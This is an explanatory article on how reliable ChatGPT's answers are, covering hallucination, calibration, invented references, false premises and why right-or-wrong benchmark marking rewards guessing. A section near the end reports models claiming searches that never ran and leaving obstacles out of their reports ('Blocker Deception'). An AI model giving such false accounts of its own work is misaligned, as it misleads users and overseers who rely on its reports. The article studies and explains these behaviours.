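# Reliability of ChatGPT answers: hallucination, overconfidence and inconsistency

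## What makes a ChatGPT answer reliable, and how an answer is produced

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public in November 2022. It runs on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use those patterns to write replies. People use it to find facts, summarise documents and draft text for publication. Some of its answers contain false statements, which often read as smoothly as the true ones.

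*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates hallucination with a short test. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same general kind as those behind ChatGPT, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, adding "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." Over three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. When the researchers asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, gave a believable but wrong title and a date one year off. Two other models invented different titles and wrongly placed the degree, one at Harvard and the other at MIT. None of the models searched the web.

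### Four properties that can fail separately

*Factual accuracy* means that an answer agrees with the facts. All three birthdays are inaccurate, but only someone who knows or finds the real date can tell.

*Consistency* means giving answers with the same meaning when a user repeats or rewords a question. "3 July" is consistent with "July 3rd" but not with "15 June". When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, anyone could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing anything about him. But consistent answers can also be wrong, as they would have been if DeepSeek-V3 had answered 3 July every time. Inconsistency does no harm when a question has several right answers. For example, a model asked to name a town in France can correctly answer Lyon one day and Nantes the next. Some tests require answers to be both correct and consistent. When OpenAI released its o3-pro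 model in June 2025, it counted a question as solved only if the model answered correctly in all four attempts, a rule that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call "4/4 reliability".

*Faithfulness* means that a text agrees with the source document it is meant to report, whether or not the source is right. It does not apply to the birthday question, which involved no document. Suppose a company's annual report misprints its number of employees as 500 when the true number is 50. A summary that repeats 500 is faithful, even though the number is false. Changing the number to 50 would make the summary accurate but unfaithful, and would mislead a reader who wanted to know what the company had published.

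*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence, whether stated in numbers or implied by its wording, matches how often it is right. If a model marks a hundred answers "70% sure" and seventy are correct, it is well calibrated. If only fifty are correct, it is overconfident. A model can be well calibrated and mostly wrong, as when it marks every answer "30% sure" and gets thirty in a hundred right. It can also be right 95 times in a hundred and still be overconfident if it presents all hundred answers as certain. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for a date only if it knew it, so each date it gave implied that it knew, even without a stated percentage. Abstaining, which means saying "I don't know", would have been better.

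How much each property matters depends on the task. Someone who needs to know what a report contains will care first about whether the answer is faithful to the report, while someone publishing a product description under their own name needs the facts to be right.

### From question to reply

Before the model answers, ChatGPT combines the user's message, the earlier conversation, standing instructions from OpenAI, and any uploaded files or search results into the text the model will work from. Software then splits this text into *tokens* (common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a number. The model therefore does not receive words letter by letter, which is one reason models have made mistakes on spelling questions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 each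 time, although the word contains only one.

The model uses the sequence of tokens to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which commonly holds 100,000 entries or more. It then converts the scores into probabilities, which add up to one, for which token comes next. If "July" gets a high probability after the words "Kalai was born in", the word fits well with the patterns the model learned in training. Likely continuations are often true, particularly when they state facts that many documents repeat, but the probability of the next token is different from the probability that the finished statement is true.

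The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the pick is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescaling so that they add up to one. The higher the temperature, the more even the probabilities become and the less often the most likely token is picked. The invented figures below show the effect on three candidate months.

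| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 65.8% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| June | 23.7% | 30.0% | 32.2% |
| January | 10.5% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

At temperature 1, two independent attempts would name the same month 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). At temperature 0.5 they would agree half the time, and as the temperature approaches zero the answer settles on July for good. If the real birthday is in autumn, every one of these answers is wrong at every temperature. Turning the temperature down buys consistency and leaves accuracy where it was. (Answers can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with sampling.)

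Once the software has picked a token, it adds the token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Later choices have to fit earlier ones, so a wrong year near the start of a biography can lead the model to write later details that match the mistake. Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to the way a model learns rather than to its writing one token at a time. They point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and their analysis applies whatever order the words are produced in.

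Many current models also generate reasoning, token by token, before the visible answer. They can use it to break a problem into steps or check a first attempt. The level of *reasoning effort* controls how much reasoning they write.

### Where the probabilities come from

A model acquires its probabilities in two stages. In the first, *pre-training*, a computer processes an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The result, a base model, approximates the distribution of the text it learned from. Pre-training does not check whether statements are true. The model learns facts to the extent that the text states them correctly and they follow a pattern or appear often enough to learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its training text well will still generate some errors, even if the text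 contains none.

The second stage, *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant. People compare or rate its replies, and further training makes replies like the highly rated ones more probable. Automated graders, often other language models, also compare or rate replies, on a larger scale than people could. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which these methods reduced some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But they also argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

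A model that answers from training alone has no information about events after its training ends, a limit OpenAI calls the knowledge cutoff. The software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol* page (2026) gives a cutoff of 1 June 2026 for GPT-6.2 Sol, the model now used in most paid chats. The model therefore needs outside information to answer a question about the autumn of 2026.

Web search and uploaded files provide that help by giving the model new text to draw on. According to OpenAI's help article *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, search tools are on by default for all models, and users can tell whether an answer used them by looking for cited web sources. Search can't reach some pages because of technical faults, paywalls or the site owner's settings. It would probably have helped with the title of Kalai's dissertation, which is public record. With search, faithfulness to the source also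 matters, because an answer can now be false if the model accurately repeats a mistaken page or misreports a correct one.

### One product, many models

ChatGPT is a product with several models, and which one writes the reply depends on the user's subscription, the part of the app and the date. In the Chat tab, paying users choose a level of effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Instant for fast replies, then Medium, High and Extra High, with a Pro option for difficult tasks. Two other parts of the app, Work and Codex, have their own models. Work is an agent mode that carries out tasks in several steps, and Codex is for programming.

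The models behind ChatGPT change quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI offered Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that paid chats moved to GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reports that OpenAI began to roll out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol adapted to everyday conversation on 23 November. The larger GPT-6.2 Astra arrived the same month, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the model for the hardest projects. The table gives the latest published information for each part of the product.

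| Part of ChatGPT | Plans | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise | GPT-6.2 Sol, chat version, from 23 November 2026 | Europa Press |
| Chat, Pro option | Eligible plans | GPT-6 Astra, as of October 2026 | OpenAI |
| Chat | Free, Go | GPT-6 Luna, from 8 October 2026 | OpenAI |
| Work and Codex | Depends on plan | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, from November 2026 | OpenAI |

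*OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 leaves ChatGPT on 23 December. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) described fans who consider the replacement inferior. These are impressions rather than measurements, but a newer model can be better at one task and worse at another.

Even the model's name may not tell users exactly which version they are getting. In August OpenAI put one version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the Chat tab and kept a different version, under the same name, in Work and Codex. GPT-6.2 Sol now has a separate chat version too, so results from testing "GPT-6.2 Sol" through OpenAI's API may not apply to what subscribers see in the Chat tab. The label "Instant" is even less specific, since OpenAI tells its business customers that the model behind it can change as newer ones become available.

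OpenAI also changes the settings of existing models. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on reasoning at two of its levels, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. According to OpenAI's model release notes, the same update also shortened reasoning at the Extended level by mistake, so people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning under the same label until OpenAI restored it on 4 February. An update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March aimed to make answers more accurate and to cut needless caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", so it could have changed both how often the answers were right and how sure they sounded. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models that month, existing conversations continued on their successors, so one long chat can contain answers from different models.

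A statement such as "ChatGPT gets one question in ten wrong" is of little use unless it specifies the model, the date and the settings, including the effort level and whether search was on.

### The word "hallucination", and what OpenAI tells users

Researchers and journalists use *hallucination* to mean a plausible statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. The term is now standard, and the Cambridge Dictionary added this sense in 2023, but many people dislike it. In humans, hallucination is a disorder of perception, and a chatbot perceives nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has called the usage "appalling" because it makes software sound human and passes off plain errors as quirks. Some prefer *confabulation*, the psychological term for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. That is closer to what happens in the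 birthday example, though it also compares the model to a human mind. In 2024, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued for *bullshit*, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On their account, even a chatbot's true statements are true by accident. That description suits pre-training fairly well but seems too strong for a finished model, because post-training reduces some falsehoods and research cited by Kalai and colleagues found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is correct.

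OpenAI also uses the term "hallucination". It warns in a help article that ChatGPT can produce incorrect or misleading output and "might sound confident—even when it's wrong". Its examples of hallucination include wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations, references to studies that do not exist, and overconfident answers to ambiguous or complex questions. The last example mixes accuracy with calibration, which are treated separately above. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT may present a single perspective as absolute truth or misrepresent the weight of scientific consensus. ChatGPT also cannot reliably tell whether it wrote a given text, and may make up an answer if asked.

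The article gives no error rates for any model or subject. It advises treating ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source", checking quotations, data, technical information and references every time, and opening the links when accuracy matters.

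## Recognising the kinds of false answer

False answers come in several kinds, and each needs a different check. The table gives an example of each.

| Kind of false answer | Example | Quickest check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference or quotation | A journal article that nobody wrote | Search for the exact title, or for the quoted words inside the source |
| Real reference, wrong finding | A working link to a paper that does not support the sentence | Search the paper for the figure or key term and read the passage around it |
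| Explanation of something that does not exist | A definition of "entermolecule chemistry" | Search for the exact name |
| Acceptance of a false premise | The location of a train crash that never happened | Ask in a new chat whether it happened |
| Wrong date or figure in a correct account | The right degree, dated a year off | Check each number separately |
| Outdated fact | GPT-5.6 Sol as the model behind paid chats | Find a page dated within the last few weeks |
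| False account of the model's own work | "I searched the web", when no search ran | Look for links to sources and open them |

### Invented references and quotations

An invented reference looks like a real one, with authors, a journal, a year and a plausible title. References follow strict formats, so a model that has learned the format can fill it with likely words whether or not the paper exists.

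In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and colleagues (2024) measured how often early models invented references. They used eleven systematic reviews about injuries and disorders of the shoulder's rotator cuff. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a fixed procedure. They gave each chatbot a review's criteria and asked for studies that met them. A reference counted as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-3.5 invented 55 of its 139 references (39.6%), GPT-4 invented 34 of 119 (28.6%), and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, invented 95 of 104. Only 13.4% of GPT-4's references were among those the human reviewers had included.

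Other experiments between 2023 and 2025 found rates from 19.9% to 91.4%, the highest being Bard's. The lowest comes from a November 2025 study of mental-health references by Linardon and colleagues. These rates are out of date because the ChatGPT models tested are no longer available in the product, and none of the experiments measured a rate for a 2026 model with search on.

More recently, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to count the invented ones. The papers came from three collections of preprints (papers posted before journal review) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

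Their software extracted the title of each reference and looked for a similar title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large research databases. This matched 95.1% of references. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed entries unlikely to be academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, and a second search left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar and accepted a title if it had a clear record there or if several papers consistently cited a work of that name.

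A title that fails all these searches may still be real, because authors misspelled titles and cited obscure works long before chatbots existed. The share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until late 2022, before language models spread, so Zhao and colleagues used that share as a baseline and counted only the rise above it as invented. This method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones.

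| Collection | Main fields | Estimated invented share of references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% |

These shares amount to about 12,700 invented references in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 for the whole year, assuming that the trend continued to December. They consider this a lower bound because they allowed for spelling errors and checked only whether each title exists.

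The true number could still be quite different. In a letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported far fewer invented references in biomedicine. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. PubMed Central papers in the larger audit have about 51 references each, so a share of 0.27% would mean roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz's group found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, but verified only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a document) or a PubMed number. That check would have missed inventions without an identifier, which probably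 explains part of the gap. Both groups place the sharpest increase in mid-2024, so the rise is better established than its size.

Faulty software can also make real references look invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined an earlier count of invented references in survey papers about AI and found that all the apparent evidence came from errors in reading PDF files. The software had joined identifiers to the text after them, dropped spaces from titles and treated pieces of tables as references. Subtracting a baseline partly protects Zhao and colleagues' results from such errors, since errors at a steady rate would affect the years before and after 2022 alike. People checking references by hand can have the same problem when a title copied from a PDF has lost a space.

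In the audit, the steepest rise in invented references began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which generate citations from live web pages. Invented references kept increasing as these tools spread, but nobody recorded which tools the authors had used, so the audit cannot show whether search made individual answers better or worse.

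Even specialists miss invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in 20 papers at language technology conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers, or 2.59% of the total, in 2025, although researchers at these conferences study the models themselves. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Invented references are missed partly because they usually appear among real ones and some carry familiar names. When the names on an invented reference matched real people, those people had 68.8% more publications than the people named on comparable real references.

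Checking a few references is a weak test. If 3 references in a list of 30 are invented, someone who checks 3 at random will miss all the invented ones 72% of the time. The reliable method is to search for every title, open the publisher's page, and compare the authors and year. A Google Scholar entry is not enough, since a growing number of entries exist there only because other papers cite them. The way to check a quotation is to search for the exact words in the source itself, because a web search may not cover the full text of a book or a paywalled article.

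### Real references credited with findings they do not contain

Suppose ChatGPT writes that "ChatGPT invented 146,932 references in 2025" and cites Zhao and colleagues. The sentence is false, even though the paper exists, the link works and the number appears in the first paragraph. The estimate covers language models from all developers, counts only invented references that ended up in papers in four collections, and includes a projection for the last months of the year.

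Citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support is an error that passes every test for invented references. Zhao and colleagues say it is more common than invented titles and harder to detect, though they give no figure. Software can look up a title in a database, but no database lists what each paper supports. Reliable automatic detection is still an open problem.

The quickest manual check is to search the source for the figure or the central term and read the whole passage around it. The reader can then check whether the answer matches the source on who or what the researchers studied, when, and what they counted. Missing qualifications are easy to overlook if the number is right. If the term does not appear, the abstract will often show whether the paper deals with the subject.

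### Explanations of things that do not exist

A model can write a fluent definition of a term that nobody has ever used. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in *PHANTOMBENCH* with 62,411 made-up names. They created technical terms by splicing real ones. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then used it to turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, conferences and other named things, they joined a common phrase to a rarer one, as in "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

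Some of their questions asked whether the thing existed. Others assumed it did and asked what it meant, when it began or where it happened. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies, and anything other than an abstention counted as a hallucination.

Six fairly small models answered questions about the full set: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and Mistral 7B. They treated the made-up thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked directly, and explained it 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Llama's low rate has a drawback, because the models that abstained most on made-up names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

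Jung and Gonen did not test any of the models that run ChatGPT. The closest they tested is GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They also tested several Gemini models. The table shows how often four of the models treated made-up technical terms as real, in a smaller set of about a thousand terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it begin? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
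| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

GPT-OSS almost always recognised a made-up term when asked whether it existed, yet it explained the meaning of such terms in 41% of its completed answers. Asking directly whether a term exists is therefore an easy first check. Llama is a partial exception because it wrongly confirmed existence more often than it invented dates. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning leave more room for a plausible answer than questions about a date or place.

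Web search should reduce these errors in ChatGPT. Jung and Gonen noticed that it often helped the current ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps abstain, probably because the search found nothing, but they did not measure the effect. Rare real terms may remain a problem, because a search can return a few pages that the model misunderstands. Across models and question types, abstention on made-up names correlated strongly with abstention on rare real names (0.78, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly with abstention on common real names (0.31).

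These explanations are easy to miss because people usually ask about terms they do not know. The quickest check is to search for the exact name in quotation marks, since an established term should appear in several independent sources. It also helps to check that the reply uses the same name as the question. Jung and Gonen found that models sometimes explained a similar-looking term without mentioning the switch. For example, a model explained the real "death-inducing signaling complex" when asked about "deathinducing excitation".

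### Questions that contain a false premise

The made-up names are one example of a wider problem, in which the question itself contains the mistake. Jung and Gonen asked Gemma 3 12B where the "Delta Air train crash", which they had invented, took place. The model answered North Tarrytown, New York, and added that the crash was also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

A question can also contain a false premise about something real. Someone might ask why a company raised its prices in March when it raised them in May, or not at all. PhantomBench covers only premises about whether something exists, so its rates do not apply to questions like this. But the danger is similar, because a model can nearly always give plausible reasons for a price rise.

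Users tend to overlook errors that come from a false premise in their own question, because they already believe the premise and the answer seems to confirm it. They can check the premise by turning it into a neutral question, such as "Did the company change its prices this year, and when?", and asking for a source. It is best to do this in a new chat, because the old one still contains the mistaken question.

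A reply that challenges a question's premise still needs checking. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had abstained and found false claims elsewhere in 11 of them. In one of their examples, Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that the Delta crash it was asked about had happened, then described a Delta plane grounded in 2017 by a train derailment near Atlanta's airport.

### Wrong details and outdated facts

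A wrong date or figure is hardest to notice when the rest of the account is correct. Readers who recognise most of an account tend to trust the parts they do not know. Checking the general outline against a good source will not expose the error, because the outline is correct. It is better to check every date, quantity and name separately, starting with those that would do most harm if wrong.

Simple arithmetic can identify claims that need checking. Retraction Watch described a 12-fold increase in invented references in the biomedical literature, but a rise from one affected paper in 2,828 to one in 277 is roughly tenfold. This may not be a mistake, since the larger figure could count references instead of papers, but anyone repeating it should check what it counts. Arithmetic can also test percentages that should add up to 100, or ages that should fit the dates beside them.

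An outdated fact is a statement that used to be true. For example, GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its references in one test in 2024, but that figure would be a poor description of ChatGPT in December 2026. Looking for confirmation can make matters worse, because old pages that agree with the answer may far outnumber new ones that correct it.

Search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the pages it finds may be out of date. For example, a model may accurately repeat a page from August 2026 saying that paid chats run on GPT-5.6 Sol, which stopped being true in October. For anything that changes, such as prices, laws, job holders and software versions, the user should ask what date the answer applies to and then open a recent page from the organisation responsible.

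### False accounts of the model's own work

ChatGPT can also give a false account of what it did to produce an answer. It may write that it searched the web when the search failed, or report a task as finished without mentioning a page it could not open. Similarly, it can answer questions about files it never received.

OpenAI tests for this before releasing models. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, researchers gave models tasks that normally require search but made the search tool unavailable. They counted how often the final message failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

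That is a large improvement, but users cannot tell from the ratio how often to expect the problem. Ten times as often could mean 50% against 5%, or 1% against 0.1%. OpenAI also ran the test without the standing instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour, so rates in ChatGPT may be lower.

OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". The chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol may behave differently.

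These false reports are easy to miss because an answer written without a search can look just like one based on a search. "I found no evidence of a recall" is reassuring only if the model searched thoroughly. Asking the model whether it searched just produces another report that may also be false. A better check is to look for links in the answer and open them to see whether they cover the question. For longer tasks, the user can compare the result with the request. If a table should cover forty suppliers, for example, the user can count the rows and then check a few that would have been hardest to fill.

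## Why the model guesses instead of saying it does not know

Kalai and colleagues trace guesses such as the three wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave to the way developers train and test models. They say pre-training produces a model that generates some false statements even if it learned only from true ones. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, so a model that guesses scores higher. They prove the claim about pre-training mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, but the claim about testing is an argument about incentives and is easier to dispute.

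### Generating statements and judging them

A program that always outputs "I don't know" never makes a false statement, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free text. Both would fail as language models, because pre-training aims to match the whole range of text people write, including sentences the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to show that fitting text well leads to errors.

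They compared generating text with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible but false, drawn at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It counts as judging a statement valid if that probability is above a cut-off, namely one divided by the number of plausible false statements. The model's error rate when generating text then has a lower limit:

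*generation errors ≥ 2 × judging errors − (valid replies ÷ false replies) − δ*

The fraction divides the largest number of valid replies to any question by the smallest number of plausible false ones. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the fraction is about 0.5%. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of the training text above it.

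The factor of two arises because valid statements make up only half of the test. Suppose the model gives probabilities below the cut-off to statements that make up 10% of the training text. It misjudges all of them, and they make up 5% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own output also falls below the cut-off. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are few valid statements and each has a tiny probability. The rest must be false, so errors make up nearly 10% of the model's output, about twice the share of the test it misjudges. A similar calculation covers false statements above the cut-off, which the model generates at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

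Pre-training tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling that probability down or up would make the model fit the training text better. Pre-training keeps making such adjustments until they stop helping.

Hallucination should therefore be common where valid and false statements are hard to tell apart. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so base models rarely misspell words. Letter counting also follows a rule, but some models apply it badly. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Birthdays follow no rule. In an OpenAI article about the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to labelling photographs of pets. Software can learn to label them "cat" or "dog" from enough examples, but it cannot learn to work out a pet's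 birthday from a photograph, however much it is trained.

Their list of causes also includes falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike those the model learned from, and problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking secure encryption.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, the theory gives a way to estimate the error rate from the training text. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about famous people whose birthdays appear many times, and 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The *singleton rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements, here 200/1,000, or 20%.

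If 20% of the birthday statements in a text are the only ones about that person's birthday, removing a statement at random has a 20% chance of leaving the text without that birthday. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new birthday statements should be about people whose birthdays are not in the text. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

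A calibrated base model imitates the text, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will belong to people whose birthdays it has never seen. Each of those dates has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so about 20% of all the birthdays it states will be wrong. The model can make these errors even if it has memorised every birthday that appeared once, because the singleton rate is an estimate of how much is missing from the text. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple procedure that memorises everything it has seen, guesses the rest at random, and has an error rate close to this limit.

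The full theorem subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate. With at least 99% probability,

*generation errors ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (smallest number of false answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ*

where N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The corrections matter for small collections. With a singleton rate of 20% and a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7% before subtracting δ. With 100 million examples it rises to 18.0%. For the 1,000 statements above, the theorem guarantees nothing, although the reasoning behind the estimate still applies.

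The theorem extends earlier work by two of the same researchers. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a similar limit for text generated without a question or the option of "I don't know". Their example was a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday. If half of such posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it generates.

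The singleton argument does not explain why models invent references, because most publications appear several times in a large collection of text. Authors list them on their websites, databases index them and other papers cite them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. If so, better models could overcome the problem.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. The share of false records these models generated rose from almost nothing when no fact appeared exactly once to about 50% when every fact did. Four small language models trained on invented biographies also hallucinated less when fewer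 facts appeared exactly once.

Miao and Kearns then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training for one of these models, T5-Small. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40% and its calibration got worse, which is the trade-off that the theory allows. In two GPT-2 models, early relatives of the models behind ChatGPT, repetition reduced hallucinations only at the start of training, by 8–10%. The experiments support the link between rare facts and false statements, but the models were tiny by current standards and the biographies were designed to fit the theory's assumptions.

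### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

None of this makes errors inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a store of answers and a calculator could avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can move a model in that direction, though it usually makes the model less well calibrated. The researchers blame the remaining guesses on how tests are marked.

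Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns zero. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. A model that guesses random birthdays for 10,000 strangers would score about 27 points on average, while one that answers "I don't know" each time would score zero. Students face the same incentive in an exam that does not deduct marks for wrong answers.

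In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent *benchmarks*, or standard tests, for comparing models. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct and so further reward bluffing.

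Kalai and colleagues note that web search reduces hallucinations, but when a search fails to produce a confident answer, right-or-wrong marking still rewards the model for guessing.

The weak point of this argument is the link between test scores and behaviour. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, but argue that developers compete on accuracy and so build models that guess. That is plausible, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports no experiment in which the same model was trained under both kinds of marking. In April 2026, the same four researchers published a later paper in *Nature* whose title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, emphasises testing.

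### A marking rule based on confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state how confident the model must be before it answers. For a confidence threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

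Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the penalty at four thresholds and the expected score for two answers, with a 60% and an 80% chance of being right.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
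|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The paper lists the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A threshold of zero is the same as ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two requirements. One is that the question must state the confidence threshold for answering, since the best balance between answering and abstaining depends on the penalty. Testers can then check whether a model abstains more as the threshold rises and whether its remaining answers become more accurate, which they call *behavioural calibration*.

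They also want the rule added to popular benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. They argue that a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence as long as the tests developers care about most continue to reward guessing.

### What accuracy hides in SimpleQA

SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, counts abstentions separately by having a grader mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built it from short factual questions that each have a single, indisputable answer, and selected them to be difficult for GPT-4. It has 4,326 questions, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a later collection of hallucination tests.

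Kalai and colleagues use results for two OpenAI models to show what accuracy does not measure. The first three rows of the table are their figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions at *t* = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |
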